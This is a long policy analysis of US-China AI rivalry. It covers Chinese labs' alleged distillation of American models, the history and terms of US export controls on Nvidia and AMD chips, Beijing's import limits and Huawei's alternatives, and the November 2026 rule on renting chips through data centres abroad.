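The founder of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted that this would slow progress, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*. ByteDance is still one of China's leading AI developers, but if the founder was right about the slower progress, distillation does help. ByteDance also has far more money and data than MiniMax or Moonshot, so the comparison is imperfect. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* predicts that losing access to distillation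 would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent laboratories like these two most.

An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The published evidence fits the second view better. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) adds up at least 44.8 million exchanges from Anthropic's earlier disclosures. It comes from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American group that wants stronger protection for the country's lead. The paper warns that these counts are the company's allegations and have not been independently verified, and that "convergence does not establish causation". On its chart, the gap was narrowest in January 2025, before most of the exchanges Anthropic has counted. Distillation has probably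 saved some Chinese companies months of work on particular skills, especially programming, but it does not account for their progress as a whole.

Better evidence may come soon. In October Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 percent. The companies that relied most on Claude should now fall behind ByteDance if copying were central to their development. The comparison will be imperfect, because they can still copy from other American models or from one another's.

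### Can developers that copied object to copying?

Critics accuse the American companies of hypocrisy because they trained their own models on other people's books, articles and code. After Anthropic's February announcement, Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, wrote: "How dare they steal the stuff Anthropic stole from human coders??" Anthropic had agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

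Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) adds that American companies build on Chinese models too. The coding tool Cursor based its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and acknowledged this only after outside developers noticed. The comparison is imperfect because Moonshot had published Kimi's weights for others to build on, so Cursor did not need false accounts to get them.

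The judge in the authors' case held that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use, but let the authors pursue their claims over the pirated copies. By the same reasoning, a company could train on answers it had obtained honestly, but would be at fault if it had lied to get them. Anthropic thus has a fair complaint about deception and a weaker one about copying as such. It can reply that its contract expressly forbids this use, whereas most authors never had the chance to set such terms. But many websites also forbid scraping in their terms, and a developer that ignored those terms has weak grounds for insisting that others follow its own.

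The companies get little help from the law. American copyright protects only works with a human author, so it doesn't cover most of what a model writes. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global that American companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation (*AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds*, 2026).

### Do chip controls also limit distillation?

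Some critics of chip export controls cite strong Chinese models as proof that the controls have failed. Anthropic replies that these models depend "in significant part" on American ones, and that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. On this view, chip controls limit distillation as well as ordinary training.

The claim is true of only part of the process. American data centres generate the answers, so a Chinese company that distils is in effect using American chips. CNAS, which supports the controls, says this spares Chinese developers' own limited computing power, and Interconnects calls distillation a "shortcut to more compute". Training on the answers does use the company's own computing power, but not much. The 400 billion tokens at the top of Lambert's estimate are less than 3 percent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek first trained its V3 model, and the computing power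 a training run needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens.

A chip shortage mainly constrains reinforcement learning, because the student model has to generate enormous numbers of its own attempts. Chip controls therefore limit what a company can build on top of distilled data much more than they limit distillation itself. They also make distillation more attractive, since a company that cannot buy enough chips has more reason to use outputs computed on someone else's. Lambert still expects restrictions on chips to achieve far more than restrictions on distillation, which is almost impossible to stop while developers sell access to their best models.

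### Who gains from restrictions

Anthropic and OpenAI would profit from a crackdown on Chinese rivals that offer similar models for less. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it accused Alibaba in June 2026, and Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asked how well such a company could defend its lead against China. Anthropic's figures may still be right, but its financial interest is a reason for someone else to check them, and outsiders cannot do that without the account records.

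The companies have won considerable official support. In April the White House published a memorandum against distillation by foreign companies, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish those responsible. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, normally fierce competitors, were sharing information about suspected distillers. The September advisory recommended that companies share more information and subtly alter their answers to suspects. Toner had warned in April that measures against distillation were likely to also catch legitimate customers. Anthropic says its safeguards could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1 percent of cases.

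Other American companies have the opposite interest. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter with Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face that urged policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised collection of data. Nvidia sells chips to developers of open-weight models, and Microsoft's cloud service hosts some of the Chinese models at issue. In August Meta released the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and emphasised that it had used distillation throughout training.

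## Advanced AI chips for China, from refusal to licensed sale

A Chinese developer that copies an American model's answers still needs processors to train its own model and serve its customers. Washington banned sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, allowed weaker chips, stopped those too, and then decided to license the H200. Meanwhile Beijing began to limit what Chinese companies could buy, so a large order now needs permission from both governments.

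### Chips designed to fit the rules

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if its TPP reached 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. BIS included the transfer rate because large training runs spread the work over thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its transfer rate cut to 400 gigabytes a second. It later made the H800 by reducing the transfer rate of the faster H100 in much the same way. Both modified chips kept the full arithmetic speed of the originals, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

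In October 2023, BIS extended its controls to the A800 and H800 (Investing News Network, *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia*, 2026). It dropped the transfer rate from the test and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip, so that companies could not sell several small, fast chips in place of a large one. Nvidia responded with the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 was just below 2,400, where a lower tier of controls began, but its memory was faster than the H100's. The fast memory made it good at inference, the running of a finished model, because a chip reads the model's weights from memory for every word it produces.

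In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 as well, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion on stock and orders it could no longer use. The administration reversed this decision three months later, during a truce in which China eased its limits on rare earths, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Chinese regulators then questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20 and steered state-backed projects away from it. Many buyers cancelled, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

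Nvidia hoped to replace the H20 with the B30A, roughly half of a flagship chip from its newer Blackwell generation. Trump had said publicly that he might allow a weakened Blackwell, but senior advisers objected, and in November 2025 the White House told federal agencies that it would not permit the sale. On 8 December Trump agreed to license the H200 instead. It has almost seven times the TPP of the H20, which the administration had stopped Nvidia from selling in April.

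| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | US decision on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 5,000 | 2,000 | Refused from October 2022 |
| Nvidia H800 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Stopped in April 2025, allowed again in July |
| Nvidia B30A (reported design) | 30,000 | 4,000 | Refused in November 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
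| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |

### The rule of 15 January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put Trump's decision into effect. It replaces the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X falls just below both limits. Nvidia's full Blackwell chips exceed both, and the B30A would have exceeded the TPP limit. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so a company cannot design a new chip to fit the limits, as Nvidia did with the A800 and the H20 under earlier rules.

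The rule also limits an exporter's shipments of each chip to China and Macau to half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States since the chip's launch, measured in total TPP. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s to American customers, it could send 500,000 to China. American customers are moving to newer chips, however, and if they bought only another 50,000 H200s, the limit would rise by 25,000. Exporters must also certify that their Chinese sales will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips for American users.

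Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory has to test a sample and confirm that the chips perform as the exporter stated. The laboratory must do this in the United States and have no financial interest in the sale.

The most complicated conditions concern remote users of the chips. A Chinese cloud company may buy H200s and rent them out, but the exporter must give BIS a list of intended users from China and seven other countries, including Russia and Iran. The buyer must screen out military users and organisations on the Entity List. Unless BIS agrees, the buyer also may not give the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone the licence does not name. Most of this information comes from the buyer. BIS promises to check it routinely by "any methods it deems appropriate", but American officials cannot easily inspect a data centre in China. In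 October 2026 a Chinese university with deep ties to the military bought H200s despite being on an American export blacklist, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026).

Chinese buyers also had a chance to comment on the licence conditions. Nvidia's top lawyer told a congressional committee that the Commerce Department shared its proposals with the company early in 2026. Nvidia asked Alibaba and ByteDance for their views, and the lawyer relayed their edits to American officials. It is unclear whether officials accepted any of them. The department replied, correctly, that agencies have long discussed proposed conditions with applicants. But a buyer that helps draft the checks on its own conduct has an interest in weak ones.

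The easier review applies only to chips going from the United States to users in China and Macau. If Alibaba wants H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia, it still faces a presumption of denial.

### How Washington takes its share

The rule does not mention money, although Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* lists the government's 25 percent cut among its conditions. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export control law bars fees for considering licence applications, so the government collects its share as an import tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States for testing before sending them to China. Asianet Newsable's *Elizabeth Warren Demands Nvidia CEO Testify* reports that this stop lets the government avoid the ban on export taxes.

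Trump first asked for 50 percent of Nvidia's China chip sales, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, proposed 15, and they settled on 25, according to testimony reported by Cameron (2026) in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*. Nvidia and AMD had agreed to 15 percent for their weaker chips in August 2025. An American company pays the share, or its customers do if it raises prices, and the rule requires nothing from the Chinese government.

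Critics object that a government that takes a share of the revenue has a reason to approve risky sales. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, said of the earlier deal that export controls "aren't bargaining chips". The sums have been modest. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended in October 2026, and a 25 percent tariff on the full price would come to about $600 million. But exporters had asked to send 3.4 million chips. At the price of about $27,000 that Reuters reported for an H200 in December 2025, the tariff on them would have exceeded $20 billion. BIS approved only about a quarter of those chips, so officials did not simply maximise revenue.

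### From licences to deliveries

BIS approved 879,000 chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee in November and reported in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Nearly 580,000 were H200s, and the remaining 300,000 or so were AMD's MI325X. Tencent got permission for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it had sought, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000.

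All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military ties, and together they received over 30 percent of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing". It is a little less surprising given that only Tencent was on the list when the Commerce Department approved the sales. The other three were added in June, but the Pentagon had briefly listed them in February before withdrawing the notice, so the Commerce Department had some warning.

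Few of these chips have reached China. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s, Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. Nvidia said in an August filing that the Chinese government was restricting some sales, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Sales then rose to $2.4 billion the following quarter. That figure covers all of Nvidia's licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. At $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 90,000 H200s, less than a sixth of the number approved by May.

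On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped the shipments. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Huang had resigned five days earlier over an affair with a former executive of a data centre company that American officials were investigating for smuggling. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November after Trump intervened.

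Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 more H200s were in storage in Hong Kong (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, CNA). At the same price, they would cost about $16 billion, far more than the licensed sales Nvidia has reported. Nvidia or its distributors may still own most of them, or the estimate may be too high.

### Beijing's limits and China's own chips

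Beijing reacted cautiously to Trump's offer of the H200. In December 2025 officials called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many chips they needed. One proposal would have required companies to buy Chinese chips in a set ratio to H200s, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). The Information reported that by July 2026 officials had told companies they could seek permission to buy limited quantities for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and should favour Chinese processors for inference. Several large internet companies have since received about 10,000 H200s each. That is nearly five times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3, though American developers now train on clusters of more than 100,000.

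The companies would buy more if they could. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on China's unofficial market in late October, roughly three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker but comply with the export rules. These orders are worth over $35 billion at list prices, but Beijing could still block the imports.

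Huawei is the main Chinese alternative. It expects its Ascend AI processors to bring in about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, and aims to produce roughly 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). The 950PR has a TPP of about 8,000, half that of an H200, so the planned output would match the processing performance of about 375,000 H200s. The chips that BIS licensed by May would match about 975,000 H200s, over two and a half times as many. Nvidia is also ahead in memory and software.

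Other Chinese companies make AI chips. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Cambricon, a chip designer in Beijing, planned to deliver 500,000 in 2026. Like Huawei, Cambricon relies on the Shanghai foundry SMIC to manufacture its chips. SMIC cannot buy extreme-ultraviolet machines, and it gets far fewer working chips from each silicon wafer than TSMC does. SMIC aims to increase its most advanced production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month.

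Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for 3 percent of the world's AI chip supply and Nvidia for nearly two-thirds, according to an opinion column carried by HeadTopics, *Trump Orders Nvidia Board to Reinstate Jensen Huang as CEO*. Huawei estimates that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. Huawei published no sales figures, but the claim is plausible because the US and Chinese governments have both been limiting Nvidia.

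### The case for denial

Supporters of denying China advanced AI chips argue that computing power limits what an AI developer can achieve, that China will be slow to replace American chips, and that even a few years' delay is valuable.

Chinese developers have provided some of the best support for the claim about computing power. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company's problem was the chip embargo and had never been money. China's leading laboratories still rely heavily on Nvidia chips to develop their flagship models, especially in early training, according to the Financial Times report in CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, argued that total computing power would "remain the engine of progress" in a letter to Lutnick quoted in The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision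 to sell Nvidia H200 chips*.

Some Chinese companies with less than a tenth of their American rivals' computing power have produced models that are only months behind, which is evidence against the claim. DeepSeek, for example, found ways to activate only a small part of its model for each word. But DeepSeek published its methods, and a company with ten times as many chips can use them and also run ten times as many experiments. Computing power clearly limits capability, but a tenfold shortage has set Chinese companies back less than most supporters of the controls expected.

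Good evidence exists on both sides about how quickly China can replace American chips. Moolenaar argued that Huawei's earlier gains came from a chip it had obtained illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies, and predicted that its next chip would be a step backwards. By TPP he was right, since the 950PR scores about a third lower than the 910C, the chip Huawei sold in 2025. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Ascend chips, run into repeated technical problems and gone back to Nvidia for training.

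Huawei has since moved up its schedule and now expects the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, three quarters earlier than first planned (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Based on the specifications Huawei published in 2025, the 960 would have about the same TPP as Nvidia's H200, which came out in 2024. If the 960 arrives in 2027 as planned, Huawei will be roughly three years behind Nvidia in single-chip performance. It will be much further behind in quantity, and it admits that it cannot meet demand.

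Much of this delay comes from controls on chip-making equipment, which the Trump administration still defends. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, told senators in June that these controls were crucial to the American lead. Someone can therefore expect Chinese substitutes to arrive slowly and still favour selling H200s, provided the equipment controls stay in place.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that the United States should not sell chips to China, because the most important period in AI development will probably come before China catches up in chip production. If he is right, even a short delay in China's access to chips could decide which country first gets systems that can do most research. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, also warned that China would "likely overtake us" if Nvidia could sell freely, according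 to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). In January, Mast's committee approved a bill to ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least two years and let Congress review other sales, as The Star's *US lawmakers seek oversight of AI chip sales after Nvidia's China win* (2026) reports.

If the decisive period comes later, or never comes, the controls will have gained a few years but left China with a stronger chip industry. The military case for controls depends less on timing. Huang has argued that the Chinese military would avoid relying on American chips, but the university's purchase of H200s in October suggests that institutions close to the military still want them. However, many military systems run on small models, which China could still build under a total ban on advanced chips.

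### The case for selling

Trump said that H200 sales would help keep American companies ahead by cutting demand for Chinese chips, according to Virginia Business' *US lawmakers want disclosure of license reviews for Nvidia H200 chip sales*. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, a written statement to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Huang (2026) argued more broadly that America does best when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology. Chinese developers who use Nvidia chips write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. To switch to Huawei's Ascend chips, they have to adapt and retest those programs, so the longer they use CUDA, the harder it is to leave. In theory, this gives a government that can stop the sales leverage over these developers. The sales also bring Nvidia money for research, while Huawei loses customers and the experience it would gain from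 serving them.

Some events support this account. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model, released in April 2026, to Huawei's chips and gave Huawei's engineers early access, which it did not offer to Nvidia or AMD. By then, according to Huang, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI processors had fallen to zero. Alibaba and Tencent offered V4 within hours, and demand for the model pushed up the price of Huawei's 950PR chip by a reported 20 percent. With few customers, Huawei would have had more trouble persuading a leading developer to adapt a model to its chips.

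China wanted its own chips before the controls. It set up a national fund for the semiconductor industry in 2014, and Huawei launched its first Ascend training chip in 2019. Nvidia was selling freely at the time, and its success did not stop either project. The controls gave Chinese companies a stronger commercial reason to join an effort the state had already begun.

The claim that sales deprive Huawei of demand is weaker still, at least for now. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, says the company has no plans for large exports because it cannot meet demand at home. If Huawei sells every chip it can make, an H200 sold to Alibaba takes no sale from Huawei and gives China more computing power. Imports could still lower Huawei's prices and leave it less profit to invest, but the state can make up for that with subsidies.

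Sales of American chips would hurt Huawei more once SMIC has enough capacity to meet demand, but by then Beijing could stop the imports. It already restricts them, admitting small numbers for training, where Huawei is weakest, and reserving inference for Chinese chips. Sales can create dependence only if the buyer's government allows it, and Beijing is preventing it. Supporters of sales can answer that Chinese companies are pressing to buy, and that Beijing may loosen its limits if China starts losing the AI race because of the chip shortage.

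Nvidia does not currently need Chinese sales to fund its research. Huang puts the lost Chinese market at about $100 billion a year. Yet Nvidia's revenue doubled to $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October, and licensed chips for China contributed about 2 percent of it, based on figures in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026). The argument for funding research with Chinese sales will matter more if American spending on data centres falls.

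### What the controls have changed

Economists have measured losses to American suppliers more directly than effects on China. In a 2024 paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Matteo Crosignani, Lina Han and colleagues used records of supply relationships to identify American companies whose Chinese customers had come under earlier export controls. They compared these suppliers' share prices with what would be expected from the wider market's movements. After the controls were announced, the shares fell about 2.5 percent relative to that benchmark, a combined loss of $130 billion in market value. The suppliers later had lower profits, fewer employees and less bank credit than similar companies. They often dropped Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, and the researchers found no sign that they replaced them with customers in the United States or allied countries.

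Share prices reflect investors' fears as well as actual events, and most of these companies did not make AI chips. Nvidia lost most of its Chinese sales and still became the world's most valuable company, because demand elsewhere exceeded what it could supply. The losses probably fell mainly on companies that sold ordinary components and did not have such excess demand.

The effect on Chinese innovation is harder to isolate. Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei used patents to measure how far Chinese and American technology separated in each field during the first two decades of the century. Chinese companies in fields that separated more filed more patents but had lower productivity and market value. These findings fit the rise in research spending that Clayton and colleagues found, but also suggest that much of this spending may duplicate foreign technology. The data predate the AI chip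 rules, and governments may push for separation in fields that are already struggling, so the relationship may not be causal.

The United States has a large lead in computing power. For a 2025 Epoch AI study, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers and found that the United States had about 75 percent of their total performance and China 15 percent. The data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners have reasons to hide their machines. The researchers also counted computers by location, so China's share excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

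The gap between models is much smaller. On 3 December 2026, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from scores published by the testing company Artificial Analysis that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Earlier in the year, it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. These estimates use different tests, so they do not prove that the gap is closing, but it clearly has not grown in the four years since the first controls.

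The small gap of three months that Raschka measured does not prove that the controls failed, because nobody knows how large it would have been without them. If the controls slowed Chinese developers by six months, China would now be three months ahead without them. If scarcity instead taught Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently and brought them forward by two months, they would now be five months behind without the controls.

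The controls also never cut off supply completely. Chinese companies bought H800s until October 2023 and H20s until April 2025, rented better chips abroad and obtained others through smugglers, and some distilled American models. Because the small gap arose under a leaky and changing policy, it is weak evidence of what a consistent ban would have done. American developers also keep some of their strongest models to themselves, so the gap between the laboratories may be larger than the gap between their products.

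Beijing's rationing may produce better evidence. If the companies that received 10,000 H200s pull ahead of similar ones that did not, it will suggest that a shortage of chips was holding companies back. The comparison will be rough, because officials probably gave chips to the companies they already considered strongest.

Benchmarks also measure the quality of a company's best model, not how many customers the company can serve. A developer with few chips can use most of them to train one strong model and then struggle to run it for millions of users or thousands of agents at once. The tripling of H200 server prices in China suggests a severe shortage of chips for running models, even though Chinese models score well.

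## Renting restricted chips through data centres in third countries

Chinese companies that are short of chips at home can also rent them abroad. Until November 2026, they could legally use Nvidia's Blackwell chips this way, although Washington does not let them buy the chips. American export rules covered the shipment of chips, but a Hangzhou company that trains a model in a Malaysian data centre receives only the finished model. BIS had advised that its rules did not cover sales of computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

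Who owned the chips therefore mattered more than who used them. Selling chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary still required a licence. The Biden administration had moved this requirement into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, and exporters began to doubt that the requirement still applied after the Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule. On 31 May 2026 BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it covered Chinese-owned firms everywhere outside the United States. But the guidance let legitimate data centre operators keep using the chips they had "until further notice", and did not mention renting.

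Renting had a few limits. BIS warned in May 2025 that supplying chips to cloud companies that train AI models for Chinese firms could be a sign of weapons or military intelligence work, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The article adds that a licence was already required if a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. This probably explains why Nvidia reportedly told its data centre clients to limit Chinese customers to 49 percent of capacity, as described in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

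### How much computing power China rents

Data centres rarely name their tenants, so outsiders have to estimate how much computing power China rents. Most analysts convert chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an H100, which ignores differences in memory and software. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, added up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and capacity on foreign clouds. It put China's total for 2026 at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, of which about 1 million, or 22 percent, were rented, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. The institute expected China to be renting 2.8 million out of a total of 8.8 million by the end of 2027.

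Other estimates are similar. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an essay published in May, started from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, excluded those that nobody could rent, and estimated that China was renting about 670,000, with very wide bounds. In November, *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, in the newsletter ChinaTalk, put the figure at about 1.2 million. Both could be right, because data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia with probable Chinese tenants added about 700,000 between January and October.

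The rented share of China's computing power is less certain than the amount rented, because it also depends on China's total. ChinaTalk estimated in April that the share was more than a third, but now estimates about a fifth. Its *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the total at 2.8 million, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The range is wide mainly because renting and smuggling are hard to see.

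Rented chips are more useful to AI developers than their share suggests. They are often newer than the chips in China, and they sit in larger clusters, which developers need to train the strongest models. ChinaTalk's estimate of the rented share rises to a third when it counts only computing power suitable for training such models. ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, who found signs that four Chinese laboratories used Blackwell chips for six leading models. The laboratories could only have rented the chips or obtained them through smugglers.

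Three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold about 94 percent of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI has linked to Chinese tenants. Chinese companies have also looked elsewhere. Moonshot was in talks with a European data centre to lease clusters of at least 8,000 Nvidia chips, and Tencent had reportedly agreed to lease 100,000 chips from the American company Oracle for five years. Oracle cancelled that lease in early November after American officials expressed concern.

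### The Megaspeed inquiry

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that serves customers from data centres in Malaysia. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), and ChinaTalk cites reports of at least $7.5 billion. American investigators suspect that some of the chips ended up in China. Sending them there would have broken the existing rules, but renting out their computing power from Malaysia was generally legal.

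The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list. Commerce agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed's sites and interviewed Alice Huang, then one of its executives, before the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation. But the Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List, so for seventeen months the most visible barrier to further sales was Nvidia's own decision not to sell.

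The case became a public quarrel when Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026, because the affair that led to his resignation involved Alice Huang, a former executive. American officials suspect her of spying for China, an accusation Beijing calls groundless. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, blamed the delay on the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, whose department "had the pen". The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American* (2026) reports that Trump said Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Trump's explanation is plausible because the department had listed nobody since October 2025, the month before the trade truce with China took effect. Reuters had also reported in June 2026 that the department was holding off on listing DeepSeek and the memory chipmaker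 CXMT.

On 23 November the department listed Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, citing a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips. BIS will review licence applications for them under a presumption of denial. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Megaspeed had said a week earlier that its business was lawful and complied with American export controls, and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. Alibaba, which owns one of the other six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, called the listing a mistake and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens* points out that a listing requires only a judgement of risk, so it does not prove that any of the seven broke the law.

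Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the H200 approvals, argued that the listing would have little effect because BIS had left out a footnote that extends such bans to foreign-made goods, including nearly all Nvidia's chips. BIS replied that supplying Megaspeed with any advanced AI chip is now illegal, wherever it is made. BIS appears to be right, because the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips already applies worldwide. The missing footnote matters mainly for weaker chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

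### The rule of 16 November 2026

A week before the listing, BIS had released a rule on renting, which took effect on 19 November as section 744.24 of the export regulations. It requires a company to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the company knows that the data centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The rule also covers access by companies from the other countries in Group D:5, such as Russia and Iran, and by foreign subsidiaries of all these companies.

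An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is easy to convert:

*12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s*

The number of chips needed to reach the limit is the same for the H200 and much lower for newer chips. A flagship Blackwell chip has a TPP of about 60,000, so about 200 reach the limit. The cluster DeepSeek used to train V3 would have been 2.7 times the limit.

BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole", so a company cannot avoid the limit by spreading one job over several buildings. Access through a middleman also counts. If a company in Singapore rents the chips and trains a model for a Chinese customer, the data centre has given that customer access. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* lists such training among the indirect arrangements that the rule covers.

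Companies that sell chips and servers are responsible for much of the checking. They must ask a foreign data centre who its customers are and who owns those customers, and keep records of the answers. If the data centre will not or cannot say, the seller must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping (National Law Review, 2026).

The rule also covers chips that data centres had already installed. Suppose a data centre in Johor bought 5,000 H100s in 2024 for Malaysian banks and now wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI company. Although no chip moves, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, so the operator needs a licence. Operators that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one risk losing access to American chips. According to The Legal 500's *'AI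 Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), BIS has not said what happens to an operator whose application it rejects or has not decided by the deadline.

One exemption lets Chinese companies rent any number of chips for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the videos or products that a user sees next, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must do nothing else and may not generate new content. The exemption matters a great deal in Johor, where the operator of the two largest sites gets 69 percent of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes to be ByteDance. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a cluster is ranking videos or training a chatbot, and McGuire warned that a broad reading of the exemption would leave an enormous loophole.

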